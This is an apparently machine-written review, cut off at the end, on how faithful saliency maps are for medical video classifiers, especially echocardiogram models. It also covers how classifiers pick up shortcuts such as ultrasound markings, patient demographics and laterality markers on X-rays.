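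In the invented hospital, a map that correctly marked the text label would score zero, and a map that always marked the valve would score 100 percent whatever the classifier did. In a related test with action videos, Hartley and colleagues compared regions from each map with boxes drawn around people. A fixed map that always marked the centre of the frame had a lower error than EP-3D on both of their networks at nearly every threshold setting, and it matched or beat Grad-CAM on one of them. Echocardiograms are filmed from standard positions, so a fixed map might do even better on them.

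STEP's 56.1 percent on UCF101-24 therefore shows that the highest points in its maps often lie on or near people performing the action, but this is only indirect evidence about the network. Gaya-Morey and colleagues sensibly suggest using the pointing game to compare trained models instead of explanation methods. If an explanation method has already passed other tests, a low score for a medical classifier could indicate a training flaw.

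### Which video method comes out best?

REVEX shows how much a map's measured faithfulness depends on the metric. Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested ten methods on three networks, using 30 correctly classified videos from each of three datasets of everyday activities. They cited STEP but did not test it or any other optimised mask.

One metric is the average drop. The software blurs the clip, most strongly in the regions the map marks as least important, then runs the classifier once and records how far the score falls. A small drop counts as good. However, a map that gives every region maximum importance leaves the clip unchanged, so it gets a perfect result for any classifier.

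The table shows some of the results for TPN, one of the convolutional networks. The pointing game used only the 30 videos that had boxes.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.150 | 0.765 | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| Video RISE | 0.179 | 0.670 | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Sliding occlusion | 0.258 | 0.571 | 40.2% | 53.3% |
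| One region blurred at a time | 0.242 | 0.657 | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| All but one region blurred | 0.404 | 0.461 | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.350 | 0.576 | 22.1% | 23.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.689 | 24.1% | 10.0% |

Video LIME ranked first on deletion and insertion, Video RISE on average drop, and sliding occlusion on the pointing game. The pointing game result is uncertain because a score of 53.3 percent is only 16 hits in 30 videos, which gives a simple 95 percent interval of about 35 to 71 percent. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also recommend measuring how much a network's score falls under random blurring and taking this into account, since some networks tolerate blur better than others.

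Newer benchmarks are larger but have not settled the question. *READ* (2026) compared attribution methods for VideoMamba, a recent family of video networks, in 54 settings (three data sets, three network sizes, three levels of attribution and two ways of perturbing the clip). Something-Something-V2 was again an exception, because on that data set a rival method, MambaLRP, had higher temporal faithfulness than READ's own method at all three network sizes.

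*READ* also includes a test that keeps only a limited number of a map's highest-ranked frames and measures the network's accuracy on them. Accuracy was higher with these frames than with evenly spaced ones. The test could suit echocardiograms because the remaining frames have no blurred or blackened regions, although removing frames changes the apparent timing of the heartbeat. On one data set, COIN, accuracy with a moderate number of selected frames could exceed accuracy on the full clip. The selected frames can therefore help the network classify a video without showing which frames it relies on when it receives all of them.

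## What have saliency maps shown in medical video studies?

Most tests of video saliency methods have used clips of everyday actions. In medical video studies, researchers tend instead to train a classifier, report its accuracy and print a few maps to show that it responds to relevant anatomy. The four main examples all concern echocardiograms. None used a perturbation method or ran an insertion, deletion or weight-scrambling test on its own maps.

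### A leaking aortic valve and the tip of the mitral valve

*Revealing Unforeseen Diagnostic Image Features With Deep Learning by Detecting Cardiovascular Diseases* (Cheng, Bosch and colleagues, 2022) trained two 3D convolutional networks on ultrasounds from a hospital in Leiden. One network detects weak pumping by the left ventricle, the chamber that drives blood into the body. The other detects aortic regurgitation, in which the aortic valve leaks. Both receive only the apical four-chamber view, which shows all four chambers from the tip of the heart. Cardiologists usually diagnose regurgitation from Doppler images, which show blood flow, so a network that detects it without them might be using signs that people overlook.

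The data set had 3,554 ultrasounds: 928 with weak pumping, 738 with regurgitation and 1,888 without significant abnormalities. The researchers removed embedded text and heart traces, evened out the brightness and resampled each heartbeat to 30 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Each network classified clips as normal, mildly diseased or substantially diseased. Accuracy was 86 percent for weak pumping and 83 percent for regurgitation, but a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 67 and 72 percent on the same test data. The regurgitation network found 71 percent of the substantial cases and 25 percent of the mild ones.

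The saliency method was DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to a clip with its response to a baseline input. It passes the difference in output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that

sum of all pixel contributions = output for the clip − output for the baseline

DeepLIFT assigns each region a positive or negative contribution to the difference between the network's output for the clip and its output for a baseline. It is not a perturbation method, because it never runs the network on a clip with one region hidden. If the output is 0.92 for the clip and 0.40 for the baseline, and one region receives 0.10 of the difference, hiding that region might lower the output by much more or much less than 0.10. The contributions also depend on the baseline, much as a perturbation map depends on its replacement content, and the article does not specify which baseline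 the researchers used.

For weak pumping, the map highlighted the heart muscle near the base of the left ventricle from early contraction to early filling, and the mitral valve during early filling. The mitral valve lets blood into the left ventricle, and its movement is related to how well the ventricle works. For regurgitation, the map highlighted the tip of the anterior mitral leaflet around when the valve opens.

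The second result has a plausible physical explanation. A leaking aortic valve lets blood flow back into the left ventricle while the ventricle relaxes, which is also when the mitral valve opens. The mitral valve's anterior leaflet lies beside the outlet to the aorta, so the leaking jet can disturb it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network may detect this disturbance or an enlarged leaflet, which an earlier study had linked to regurgitation, but they say the mechanism remains unclear.

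The two explanations lead to different predictions. Freezing the leaflet should remove most of the evidence if the network relies on the disturbed movement, but one frame with the valve open may be enough if it relies on the leaflet's size. The direction of the jet also varies between patients. If the network relies on the jet's effect on the leaflet, it should do better on patients whose jet strikes the leaflet than on patients with an equally severe leak whose jet misses it.

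The published maps do not test either idea. They show a single normal clip, the one with the highest average probability of being normal across the two networks, and highlight pixels that supported the answer "normal". Even if a normally opening leaflet counts as evidence of health, a disturbed leaflet may not be the main evidence of disease. Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern was similar in most normal clips but that the highlighted regions differed from one diseased clip to another, which they suspect is because diseased hearts vary more. Their online repository has further examples, including diseased hearts, but the article gives no count.

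The regurgitation network learned to separate leaking valves from hearts with no significant abnormality, so it could also have used any change common in heart patients. Adding patients with other heart diseases and a healthy aortic valve would show whether the leaflet sign is specific to regurgitation. Because the records were anonymised, the researchers could not keep all of a patient's ultrasounds in the same part of the data, so the same heart may appear in both training and test clips. This could inflate the accuracy.

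Later work makes it more plausible that this view contains useful information about leaking valves. *Artificial intelligence assessment of valvular disease and ventricular function* detected mitral and tricuspid leaks from a single two-dimensional four-chamber view. Performance was weaker for mitral leaks on bedside scans by doctors who were not cardiologists (AUC 0.72). These results concern different valves and provide no evidence about the leaflet tip.

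### Two aortic stenosis models with equal accuracy and different maps

Holste and colleagues first trained their stenosis classifier, EchoCLR, on unlabelled echocardiograms by having it match videos of the same patient and put shuffled frames back in order. They then trained it on 5,311 labelled examinations. For comparison, they trained the same type of network that had been pretrained on Kinetics-400, a collection of everyday action videos.

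When trained on the full training set, the two models detected severe stenosis about equally well. On the internal test set, the AUC was 0.934 for EchoCLR and 0.938 for the comparison model. On examinations from a later year at the same hospital, it was 0.947 and 0.954. Only 20 of those 2,040 examinations showed severe stenosis, so the AUCs for that year are fairly uncertain.

EchoCLR's Grad-CAM maps, however, lay closer to the aortic valve and the ring of tissue around it, while the comparison model's were more diffuse and often covered the whole left atrium, the chamber that collects blood from the lungs. Holste and colleagues present EchoCLR's maps as more interpretable, because the atrium should not necessarily matter for diagnosing stenosis.

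The atrium may still contain indirect evidence of stenosis. Severe stenosis makes the left ventricle work harder, and a thick, stiff ventricle can raise the pressure in the atrium and enlarge it. A diffuse map could therefore correctly show that a model uses these wider effects of the disease. It could also result from how Grad-CAM reads a particular layer, even if both models use the same evidence. Replacing the atrium in the same clips and comparing the fall in each model's score would help distinguish these explanations. Without that test, the results show only that the model with the neater maps was not more accurate.

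Holste and colleagues printed maps for four clips, chosen because the comparison model was most confident that they showed severe stenosis. The maps allow a direct comparison on the same clips, which the other studies lack. But such clips probably show the disease most clearly, and a model may use different evidence when the valve is hard to see.

### What disappears between the network and the printed map

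EchoCLR's saliency maps are computed at a much lower resolution than they appear to have in the pictures. Holste and colleagues gave the network the first 32 frames of a video, each 112 by 112 pixels, and applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional block. The resulting map had 7 by 7 positions in space and 4 in time, or 196 values for 401,408 pixel positions. Each value corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels and 8 frames.

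Software then enlarged the map to the size of the clip by interpolation, which fills in values between the original ones. This makes the map smooth but adds no information. In the invented stenosis clip, the valve was 22 pixels wide, less than one and a half blocks. At this resolution, Grad-CAM can suggest that the area around the valve matters, but it cannot distinguish the leaflets from the ring that holds them.

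The researchers then reduced the enlarged map to a single picture by taking the highest value that each pixel reached at any time. The following invented values show the effect:

| Region | Frames 1–8 | Frames 9–16 | Frames 17–24 | Frames 25–32 | Printed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, highlighted briefly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Valve, highlighted throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
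| Atrium, highlighted briefly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first two rows look identical in print. A reader also cannot tell that the valve in the first row and the atrium in the third were important at different times, or when in the heartbeat each one mattered. The article overlays the map on the first frame, so if the highest value came from a later frame, the colour may cover tissue that was elsewhere when that later frame was recorded.

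EchoCLR trained on 16-frame clips, but the maps explain its output for 32-frame clips. The network can process both lengths, though a map of a 16-frame clip would have had only two positions in time if the network compressed it at the same rate.

*Semantic-aware Temporal Channel-wise Attention for Cardiac Function Assessment* (2023) describes another echocardiogram model that compresses time by the same amount, from 32 positions to 4. This happens before the step from which the researchers compute a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. They concluded that they could not obtain a map for each frame, and instead made one map per clip to show important regions in space only. Interpolation would have produced 32 maps, but they would not have been independent measurements.

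Changes in saliency maps over time can be hard to interpret. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) used four measures to study how Grad-CAM maps change during a video. The maps came from a model that outlined parts of the heart but made no diagnosis. Maps from the model's intermediate recurrent layers were much less consistent over time than maps of its final output. The measures could not show whether the maps changed because the network was tracking changes in the heart or because the maps themselves were unstable. The study recommends comparing the maps with independent measurements of cardiac motion, such as optical flow.

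### Newborns whose labels came from the shape of the septum

Pulmonary hypertension is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It raises the pressure in the right ventricle, and this pressure pushes against the septum, the wall between the ventricles. In a cross-section of a healthy heart, the septum curves around the left ventricle. As the disease worsens, the septum flattens and may eventually bulge into the left ventricle.

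Ragnarsdottir, Ozkan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Prediction of Pulmonary Hypertension in Newborns Using Echocardiograms*, trained one network for each of five standard views. They used 936 videos of 192 newborns for training and validation, and 375 videos of another 78 newborns for testing, all from one hospital. A senior paediatric cardiologist graded the disease from the appearance of the septum in a cross-sectional view. Each network processed clips of 12 frames, about one heartbeat, and a vote across the views determined the diagnosis. Each saliency map therefore explains one network's contribution to the vote.

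In the cross-sectional view of the heart, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the region where the left ventricle changes shape. In a lengthwise view, they highlighted the septum and the area around the left atrium and the aorta. Ragnarsdottir and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the features that a teaching manual recommends for diagnosis.

The cross-sectional result is expected, because the cardiologist graded the septum in this view and the network learned to reproduce the grades. A highlighted septum may therefore be a useful check on the network and on Grad-CAM, but it is not independent evidence that the network detects high pressure in the lungs, which can only be measured directly with a catheter in the heart. The lengthwise view is more informative about this because its labels came from a different view.

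The networks that these maps explain performed worse on new patients. Balanced accuracy for three grades of severity (the share of correct answers in each grade, averaged across grades) fell from 0.73 in cross-validation to 0.48 on the test newborns for the cross-sectional network, and from 0.72 to 0.44 for the lengthwise network. Random guessing would give 0.33. The maps did not reveal this weakness, because a map can highlight the right structure even when the network grades it badly.

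Another experiment in the same study supports the role of the septum without using maps. The researchers trained separate still-image networks to detect the disease from about ten frames of each cross-sectional video. The AUC was 0.95 with frames in which the ventricles were smallest, 0.93 with random frames and 0.87 with frames in which the ventricles were largest. This order fits the septum's role, because the septum changes shape most clearly when the heart contracts, but the difference between the first two values is small compared with the variation between training runs. The experiment also shows only where useful information is available, and the video network may not use that information.

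A follow-up study used a measured label. Michel, Ozkan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated detection of neonatal pulmonary hypertension in echocardiograms*, calculated the eccentricity index of the left ventricle at the end of contraction:

eccentricity index = diameter perpendicular to the septum / diameter parallel to the septum

A round ventricle has an index of 1, and a flatter septum lowers it. The researchers labelled examinations below 0.82 as diseased and those of 0.87 or more as healthy. They excluded those in between, which were 14 of the 199 in the training and validation sets and 2 of the 77 in the test set. Combining all five views gave an AUC of 0.90 on the test set with still-image networks and 0.87 with video networks.

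The Grad-CAM maps again highlighted the septum in cross-section, and the septum, left atrium and aortic root lengthwise. The label is now a ratio of two diameters in a single frame, which explains why still images were enough. It also means that an accurate network almost has to use the shape of the left ventricle or something closely linked to it. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that removing the borderline cases may have contributed to the improvement over the 2024 study's results. One examiner recorded all the scans on one machine, so the agreement between the two studies' maps shows that the finding is repeatable in this hospital. Showing that it is general would require maps from other hospitals.

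### Models that combine several views

A saliency map of one video is harder to interpret when the network combines information from several videos. Barrios, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Multiview deep learning improves detection of major cardiac conditions from echocardiography*, built a network that processes three views separately and then combines their features in shared layers. They masked text burned into the videos and compared the network with single-view networks and with a simple average of the three single-view scores.

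| Task | Patients | AUC, best single view | AUC, average of three | AUC, combined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality of the ventricles | 20,504 | 0.851 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Impaired filling of the heart | 6,643 | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.836 |
| Substantial valve leakage | 18,573 | 0.836 | 0.891 | 0.904 |

For impaired filling, the combined network did clearly better than the average, which suggests that it uses relationships between the views. Three separate heat maps could show an important region in each view, but not which combination of regions raised the score. A perturbation analysis could hide regions in two views at once and compare the effect with that of hiding each region alone.

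Impaired filling also makes it hard to judge whether a saliency map is plausible. Cardiologists do not normally diagnose it from these videos without Doppler, so they have not agreed where a map should be bright. As with the mitral leaflet in the study by Cheng and colleagues, an unfamiliar bright region could be a discovery or a mistake, and a cardiologist's approval would be weak evidence of which it is.

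### Optimised masks are missing from the medical video evidence

Three of the four main studies used Grad-CAM, and the fourth used DeepLIFT. Four studies are too few to show how common each method is in medicine. The 87 publications that Kolarik and colleagues retrieved for their 2023 survey don't measure this directly either, because they include general work on explainability and studies of other medical images.

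A short literature search found no medical video study that used STEP or another optimised mask, though such studies may exist. Li and colleagues used everyday videos in their evaluations, and researchers who apply optimised perturbations to medical data have mostly worked with still images or three-dimensional scans.

*Relevance maps*, a study of brain tumours in MRI scans, compared an optimised perturbation with Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM map was so small that enlarging it to 128 positions in each direction gave no meaningful outline of the tumour. The optimised perturbation matched the tumour outlines better, and even simple perturbations could do better than Grad-CAM. EchoCLR's maps have the same resolution problem, so optimised masks might also give sharper maps of echocardiograms. But the MRI comparison measured overlap with the tumour, which, like the pointing game, tests plausibility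 rather than faithfulness.

The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a study that applied Fong's 2017 method alongside Grad-CAM and another gradient method. Fong's method gave relatively stable maps but took longer to compute. The survey also covers a classifier for cross-sectional scans of the retina, where replacing tissue with a generated healthy version worked better than blurring it or filling it with a constant colour. Neither result covers the time dimension or the movement that can remain after blurring.

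The 2023 study of cardiac function provides one small piece of evidence about how a medical video model reacts to missing pixels. It set random pixels to zero in test videos, although the model had never encountered missing pixels in training. With half the pixels missing, the model's predictions still accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the measured values. But scattered gaps leave the outline of the heart visible, so the model might react quite differently to a single continuous mask that hides 95 percent of the clip.

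### How many maps support the conclusions?

The four main studies drew broad conclusions from few printed examples:

| Study | Method | Maps in the article | Choice of examples | Maps from a second model for the same task | Errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | DeepLIFT | One normal clip, mapped for two tasks | Most confident normal case | No | None |
| Holste and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Four clips, mapped for two models | Most confident stenosis predictions | Yes | None identified |
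| Ragnarsdottir and colleagues | Grad-CAM | A few newborns with no, mild or severe disease | Random | No | None identified |
| Michel and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Healthy and diseased infants in two views | Not stated | No | None identified |

Ragnarsdottir and colleagues write that they analysed the maps of the entire population, which would be much stronger evidence than the printed examples. But they don't report how they decided whether a map highlighted the septum, how many maps did, or how many highlighted something else. None of the four articles describes independent readers who judged the maps without knowing the diagnosis.

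A handful of example maps can easily miss a shortcut. If a classifier relies on a shortcut in 20 percent of clips, and the shortcut is always visible in the map, there is a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that four randomly chosen maps would all miss it. An analyst would need 59 random maps to have a 95 percent chance of finding a shortcut that affects 5 percent of clips. The calculation does not apply to maps chosen from the most confident predictions, because a shortcut may be more or less common among them than in the rest of the data.

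Researchers who count highlighted regions need a rule for what qualifies as highlighted. *Can Deep Learning Diagnostic Networks Be Used To Better Understand Morphologic Diagnostic* (2022), a conference poster from the echocardiography software company Ultromics, used such a rule for a network that detected cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. It divided the walls of each chamber into segments, scored each segment of the Grad-CAM map from 1 to 3 by colour, and compared the average scores of patients with and without the disease. Other readers can repeat this scoring more easily than a visual impression, but the scores still depend on the colour scale, and they measure where the map is bright rather than what the network needs.

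Maps of the clips that the network misclassified may be the most informative. Cheng and colleagues' regurgitation network missed about 26 of 91 substantial cases and 43 of 57 mild ones in the test set. If the maps of those clips also highlighted the tip of the mitral leaflet, the network may have treated a diseased leaflet as normal, or the sign may have been absent from the clips. If they highlighted other places, the leaflet would explain less of the network's behaviour than the published example suggests.

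## When is a highlighted region a shortcut and when is it a clinical sign?

An unexpected region on a saliency map, such as the tip of the mitral valve in Cheng and colleagues' network for leaking aortic valves, may contain either a clinical sign that doctors have overlooked or a shortcut. An expected region may also contain either one. To tell which, an analyst has to find out what feature in the region the classifier uses and how that feature got into the clip.

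The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term "shortcut learning" only when a model relies on a feature that is spuriously correlated with the diagnosis. Such a correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. Even if researchers can identify the scanner or hospital from a network's internal values, the network's diagnoses may not depend on either.

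### How shortcuts enter a clip

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artefacts with a clear location, such as rulers and plasters in skin photographs, from those without one, such as slight colour or brightness shifts between scanners. A saliency map can point only to the first kind. The table applies this distinction to medical video, where "sector" means the wedge-shaped part of the screen that contains the ultrasound image.

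| Feature | How it can come to predict the diagnosis | Could a map mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burned-in text and calipers | Staff label or measure some scans and not others | Yes, but calipers often lie on the anatomy |
| Sector border | Clinics use different machines, depths and widths | Yes, along the edge of the image |
| Brightness, contrast and sharpness | Clinics use different machines and settings | No, every pixel carries them |
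| Instruments in view | Staff treat or sample tissue that already looks diseased | Yes |
| Lighting | The operator points the light at suspicious tissue | Partly, as a bright area with no clear edge |
| Choice of view | Staff record extra views when they suspect a disease | No, the whole picture changes |
| Frame rate | It depends on the machine and its settings | No |
| Clip length | Staff record for longer when they see something abnormal | Only if software fills short clips with blank or repeated frames |
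| Age, sex and other illnesses | The disease is more common in some groups | Not separately, because they alter the anatomy itself |

Instruments and lighting matter most in surgery and endoscopy. In keyhole gallbladder operations, for example, both tend to coincide with the tissue that is safe to cut. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examined this correlation.

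Sharpness and contrast are documented shortcuts in still images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detective" networks to search for image properties in collections of chest X-rays. If a detective can separate the covid-19 X-rays from the others, the property it detects predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A perturbation mask is poorly suited to finding such a shortcut. If the mask replaces content with blur, the masking itself changes the clip's sharpness.

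Differences in frame rate are even harder to see on a saliency map. Suppose a network receives every other frame of a 32-frame stretch of video, or 16 frames in total. The stretch lasts 0.64 seconds at 50 frames per second and 1.28 seconds at 25. A heart that beats 75 times a minute takes 0.8 seconds per beat, so the input covers 0.8 of a beat at 50 frames per second and 1.6 beats at 25, and the same heart appears to beat twice as fast at the lower rate. If the specialist clinic records at one rate and the general ward at the other, apparent speed predicts the diagnosis. A faithful map would highlight the moving heart walls, and a cardiologist would approve of it. Cheng and colleagues resampled each heartbeat to 30 frames, which removes most of this difference.

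Some shortcut cues lie outside the image, so no pixel of the image corresponds to them. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to outline skin lesions in photographs, most of which show the lesion near the centre. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the picture so that their filters can work at the edge. The network learned to treat pixels near these zeros as background, so it had trouble outlining lesions near the edge of a photograph. Training on randomly cropped pictures removed the problem.

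### Text and calipers in ultrasound

During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer looks for standard views of the fetus, freezes the image and adds text and calipers (small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement), so these markings indicate which view the sonographer believed the image showed. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network relied on the markings. The network sorted still images into head, abdomen, thigh bone and other. They trained it on 2,830 images, all with markings, and repeated the training ten times with different samples.

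Average accuracy was 97.0 percent on new images with markings and 85.6 percent on images without them. Sonographers measure the best images, so the unmarked ones were also of lower quality, and the markings may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers erased the markings from the training images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, accuracy on the unmarked images rose to 93.8 percent. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the markings.

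Erasing the markings from the training images barely changed accuracy on images from another country, none of which had markings (80.5 percent before, 80.8 percent after). The images from that country included scans from earlier in pregnancy and a different mix of "other" views, so removing one shortcut may have done little about the remaining differences between the two sets.

Lin, Weng and colleagues avoided the difference in quality by testing the same images with and without markings. They used networks that outline organs and a dataset of 3,775 images from the third trimester. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the sum of their areas. They also analysed 110 screen recordings of examinations, in which the sonographer freezes an image and then adds markings, and compared the network's outlines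 on the frozen image before and after the markings appeared.

| Structure | Dice with markings | Dice with markings erased | Agreement before and after marking | Same, after training on erased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Thigh bone | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 97.0% |

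The recordings are especially good evidence because the tissue on the screen does not change and no software has edited it, so when the outline shifts, the markings are the obvious cause. The result shows that markings can change a network's output on ultrasound recordings. It doesn't show how common this is among video classifiers that diagnose disease, because this network outlined organs in separate frames.

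The markings in these images lay on top of the relevant anatomy, so cropping to the sector would not remove them. A coarse map that highlighted the fetal head could not show whether the network had used the skull or the calipers across it.

Much of the text in echocardiograms lies outside the sector. In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise four standard views from single frames. The network's Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted the text and measurements in the black area around the sector. It was 97.7 percent accurate on patients from the same hospital and 88.7 percent accurate on healthy volunteers from 18 other sites.

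Bransby and colleagues then trained the network on images whose surroundings they had swapped at random, so that the text no longer predicted the view. Accuracy fell slightly at the original hospital, to 96.9 percent, and rose to 92.4 percent at the other sites, which narrowed the gap from 9.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The share of the maps' total value inside the sector rose from 79.5 to 85.6 percent at the other sites. The maps had revealed a real problem in this case, but the retraining was stronger evidence of it. Another training method, which mixes pairs of images, lowered the share inside the sector to 73.2 percent without reducing accuracy at the other sites, which was 89.1 percent.

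### Patient traits that show in the heart

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) studied a cue that a saliency map cannot separate from the anatomy. The researchers trained 3D convolutional networks to predict a patient's age, sex and race from echocardiogram videos, using 433,469 videos from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. They first removed everything outside the ultrasound sector, so the networks could not use text burned into that area.

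A network trained at Stanford recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 on other Stanford patients and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Its average error for age was 7.4 years at Stanford and about 9 years at Cedars-Sinai. Age and sex affect the size and shape of the heart. Race was harder to predict, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Standard heart measurements hardly differ between racial groups, so Duffy and colleagues suspected that the networks were detecting other traits that differed between the groups in these hospitals.

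To test this, they built training sets in which sex or age predicted race to a chosen degree. With a sex bias of 80 percent, for instance, 80 percent of the white patients were men and 80 percent of the other patients were women. As they varied the bias, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the highest bias, it came close to the AUC for sex or age. In the reverse experiment, the AUC stayed at 0.81 to 0.83 for sex and 0.80 to 0.84 for age group, however strongly race predicted them.

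Simple arithmetic shows how a network could get such results without any direct information about race. Suppose its score depends only on the patient's sex, which it recognises with an AUC of A, and that the sex bias is b. Then

AUC for race = 0.5 + (2b − 1) · (A − 0.5)

When A is 0.84, the AUC for race is 0.50 at a bias of 50 percent, 0.70 at 80 percent and 0.84 at 100 percent. These values assume that the bias is the same in the test patients as in the training patients. If sex and race were unrelated in the test patients, the same network's AUC for race would be 0.50.

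The same arithmetic applies to a disease. If 80 percent of a hospital's stenosis patients are over 65 and 80 percent of its other patients are younger, a network that distinguishes the two age groups with an AUC of 0.84 can detect stenosis with an AUC of 0.70 without using the valve. Its saliency maps would highlight the heart, because the signs of age are there.

Age may also be useful evidence, since severe stenosis is more common in older people. But a doctor will read the score as evidence from the valve and may then count the patient's age a second time. The score will also mislead in a clinic where most patients are old, whether or not they have stenosis. Whether age is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure.

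In Duffy and colleagues' data, a simple model that used only the patients' other illnesses separated white patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as their video network did at Cedars-Sinai. Many of those illnesses visibly change the heart. The study did not establish which changes the networks used, and *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a more recent paper on hidden biases, still describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

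### How maps helped to expose shortcuts in covid-19 X-rays

The best-known case of saliency maps helping to uncover shortcuts comes from still images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of classifier that many groups had published early in the pandemic. The 408 X-rays of patients with covid-19 came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays without it came from one American hospital. A classifier could therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly by recognising the source. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

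The researchers then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from ordinary comparison images to the X-ray being explained. Because Expected Gradients is a gradient method, the study doesn't show what an optimised mask would have highlighted. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side and differed between the two sources.

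DeGrave and colleagues did not stop at the maps. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the classifier's output:

- In the negative X-ray, the log odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million.
- In the positive X-ray, they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

They compared this with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that only four random patches raised the negative X-ray's score more, and that none lowered the positive X-ray's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57.

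These figures describe individual images, so they don't show how often the markers decide a diagnosis.

The maps made the markers easy to suspect because letters in a corner are obviously not lung disease. Positioning was harder to suspect because the diaphragm and the outline of the heart are anatomy, and a reader has to know that radiologists don't normally use them to look for covid-19. In the Allen School (2021) account of the study, Janizek said that a classifier may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only across many.

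Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the Spanish data too, and that positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in similar ways in both data sets. Part of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

### Artefacts that are also clinical signs

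The word "artefact" has two senses, which causes confusion here. In machine learning, it usually means something in the data that is unrelated to the disease, such as a text label. In ultrasound, it means a pattern on the screen that does not correspond to a structure at that position in the body. Such a pattern can be a valuable sign.

The preprint review *Artificial Intelligence for Lung Ultrasound Interpretation* (2026) explains that lung ultrasound depends on such signs. Air reflects sound strongly, so a healthy lung produces repeated echoes that appear as bright horizontal lines called A-lines. When the lung contains less air, bright vertical lines called B-lines appear. Three or more B-lines are clinically relevant and may indicate pneumonia or a disease of the tissue between the air sacs.

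A map that highlights B-lines is highlighting something that is both an artefact and a clinical sign. The map may look odd to someone who expects it to mark an organ, because no structure in the body has the shape of a B-line. Developers who remove every artefact could erase the evidence that the classifier should use.

Even when a saliency map highlights B-lines, the classifier can be using a shortcut in the same pixels. The review notes that the operator's experience, the patient's anatomy and the equipment settings all affect the quality of lung ultrasound images. One hospital might treat most of the pneumonia patients and set its machines to show bright lines more strongly. A classifier might then respond to the number of B-lines, which is a clinical sign, or to their brightness, which reflects the settings, and the map would look the same in both cases.

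The review found ten studies that used saliency maps to show which image regions a lung ultrasound classifier relied on. Two of them used 3D networks on video. According to the review, their evaluations measured classification and could not precisely measure how well the maps located the findings.

### Four combinations of region and feature

The place that a map highlights and the nature of the feature there can combine in four ways.

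| | Sign of the disease | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected region** | A flattened septum in a newborn with pulmonary hypertension | A pacing lead inside a weak heart |
| **Unexpected region** | A left atrium that severe aortic stenosis has enlarged | A laterality marker on a chest X-ray |

Doctors recognize a flattened septum by its shape. If a classifier also responds to that shape, the map and the cardiologist's reading of it are both correct. However, the map cannot show whether the classifier responded to the septum's shape, brightness or position.

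Treatment often leaves something at the site of the disease. Pahde and colleagues list pacemakers among the known artefacts in chest X-rays, in a study whose tasks included detecting an enlarged heart. Lin, Weng and colleagues mention chest tubes, which are commonly used to treat a collapsed lung and which classifiers have used to recognise it. In an echocardiogram, a pacing lead appears as a bright line inside the heart.

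Suppose a classifier for weak pumping gives these average scores:

| Patients | With a pacing lead | Without a pacing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Normal pumping | 0.80 | 0.10 |

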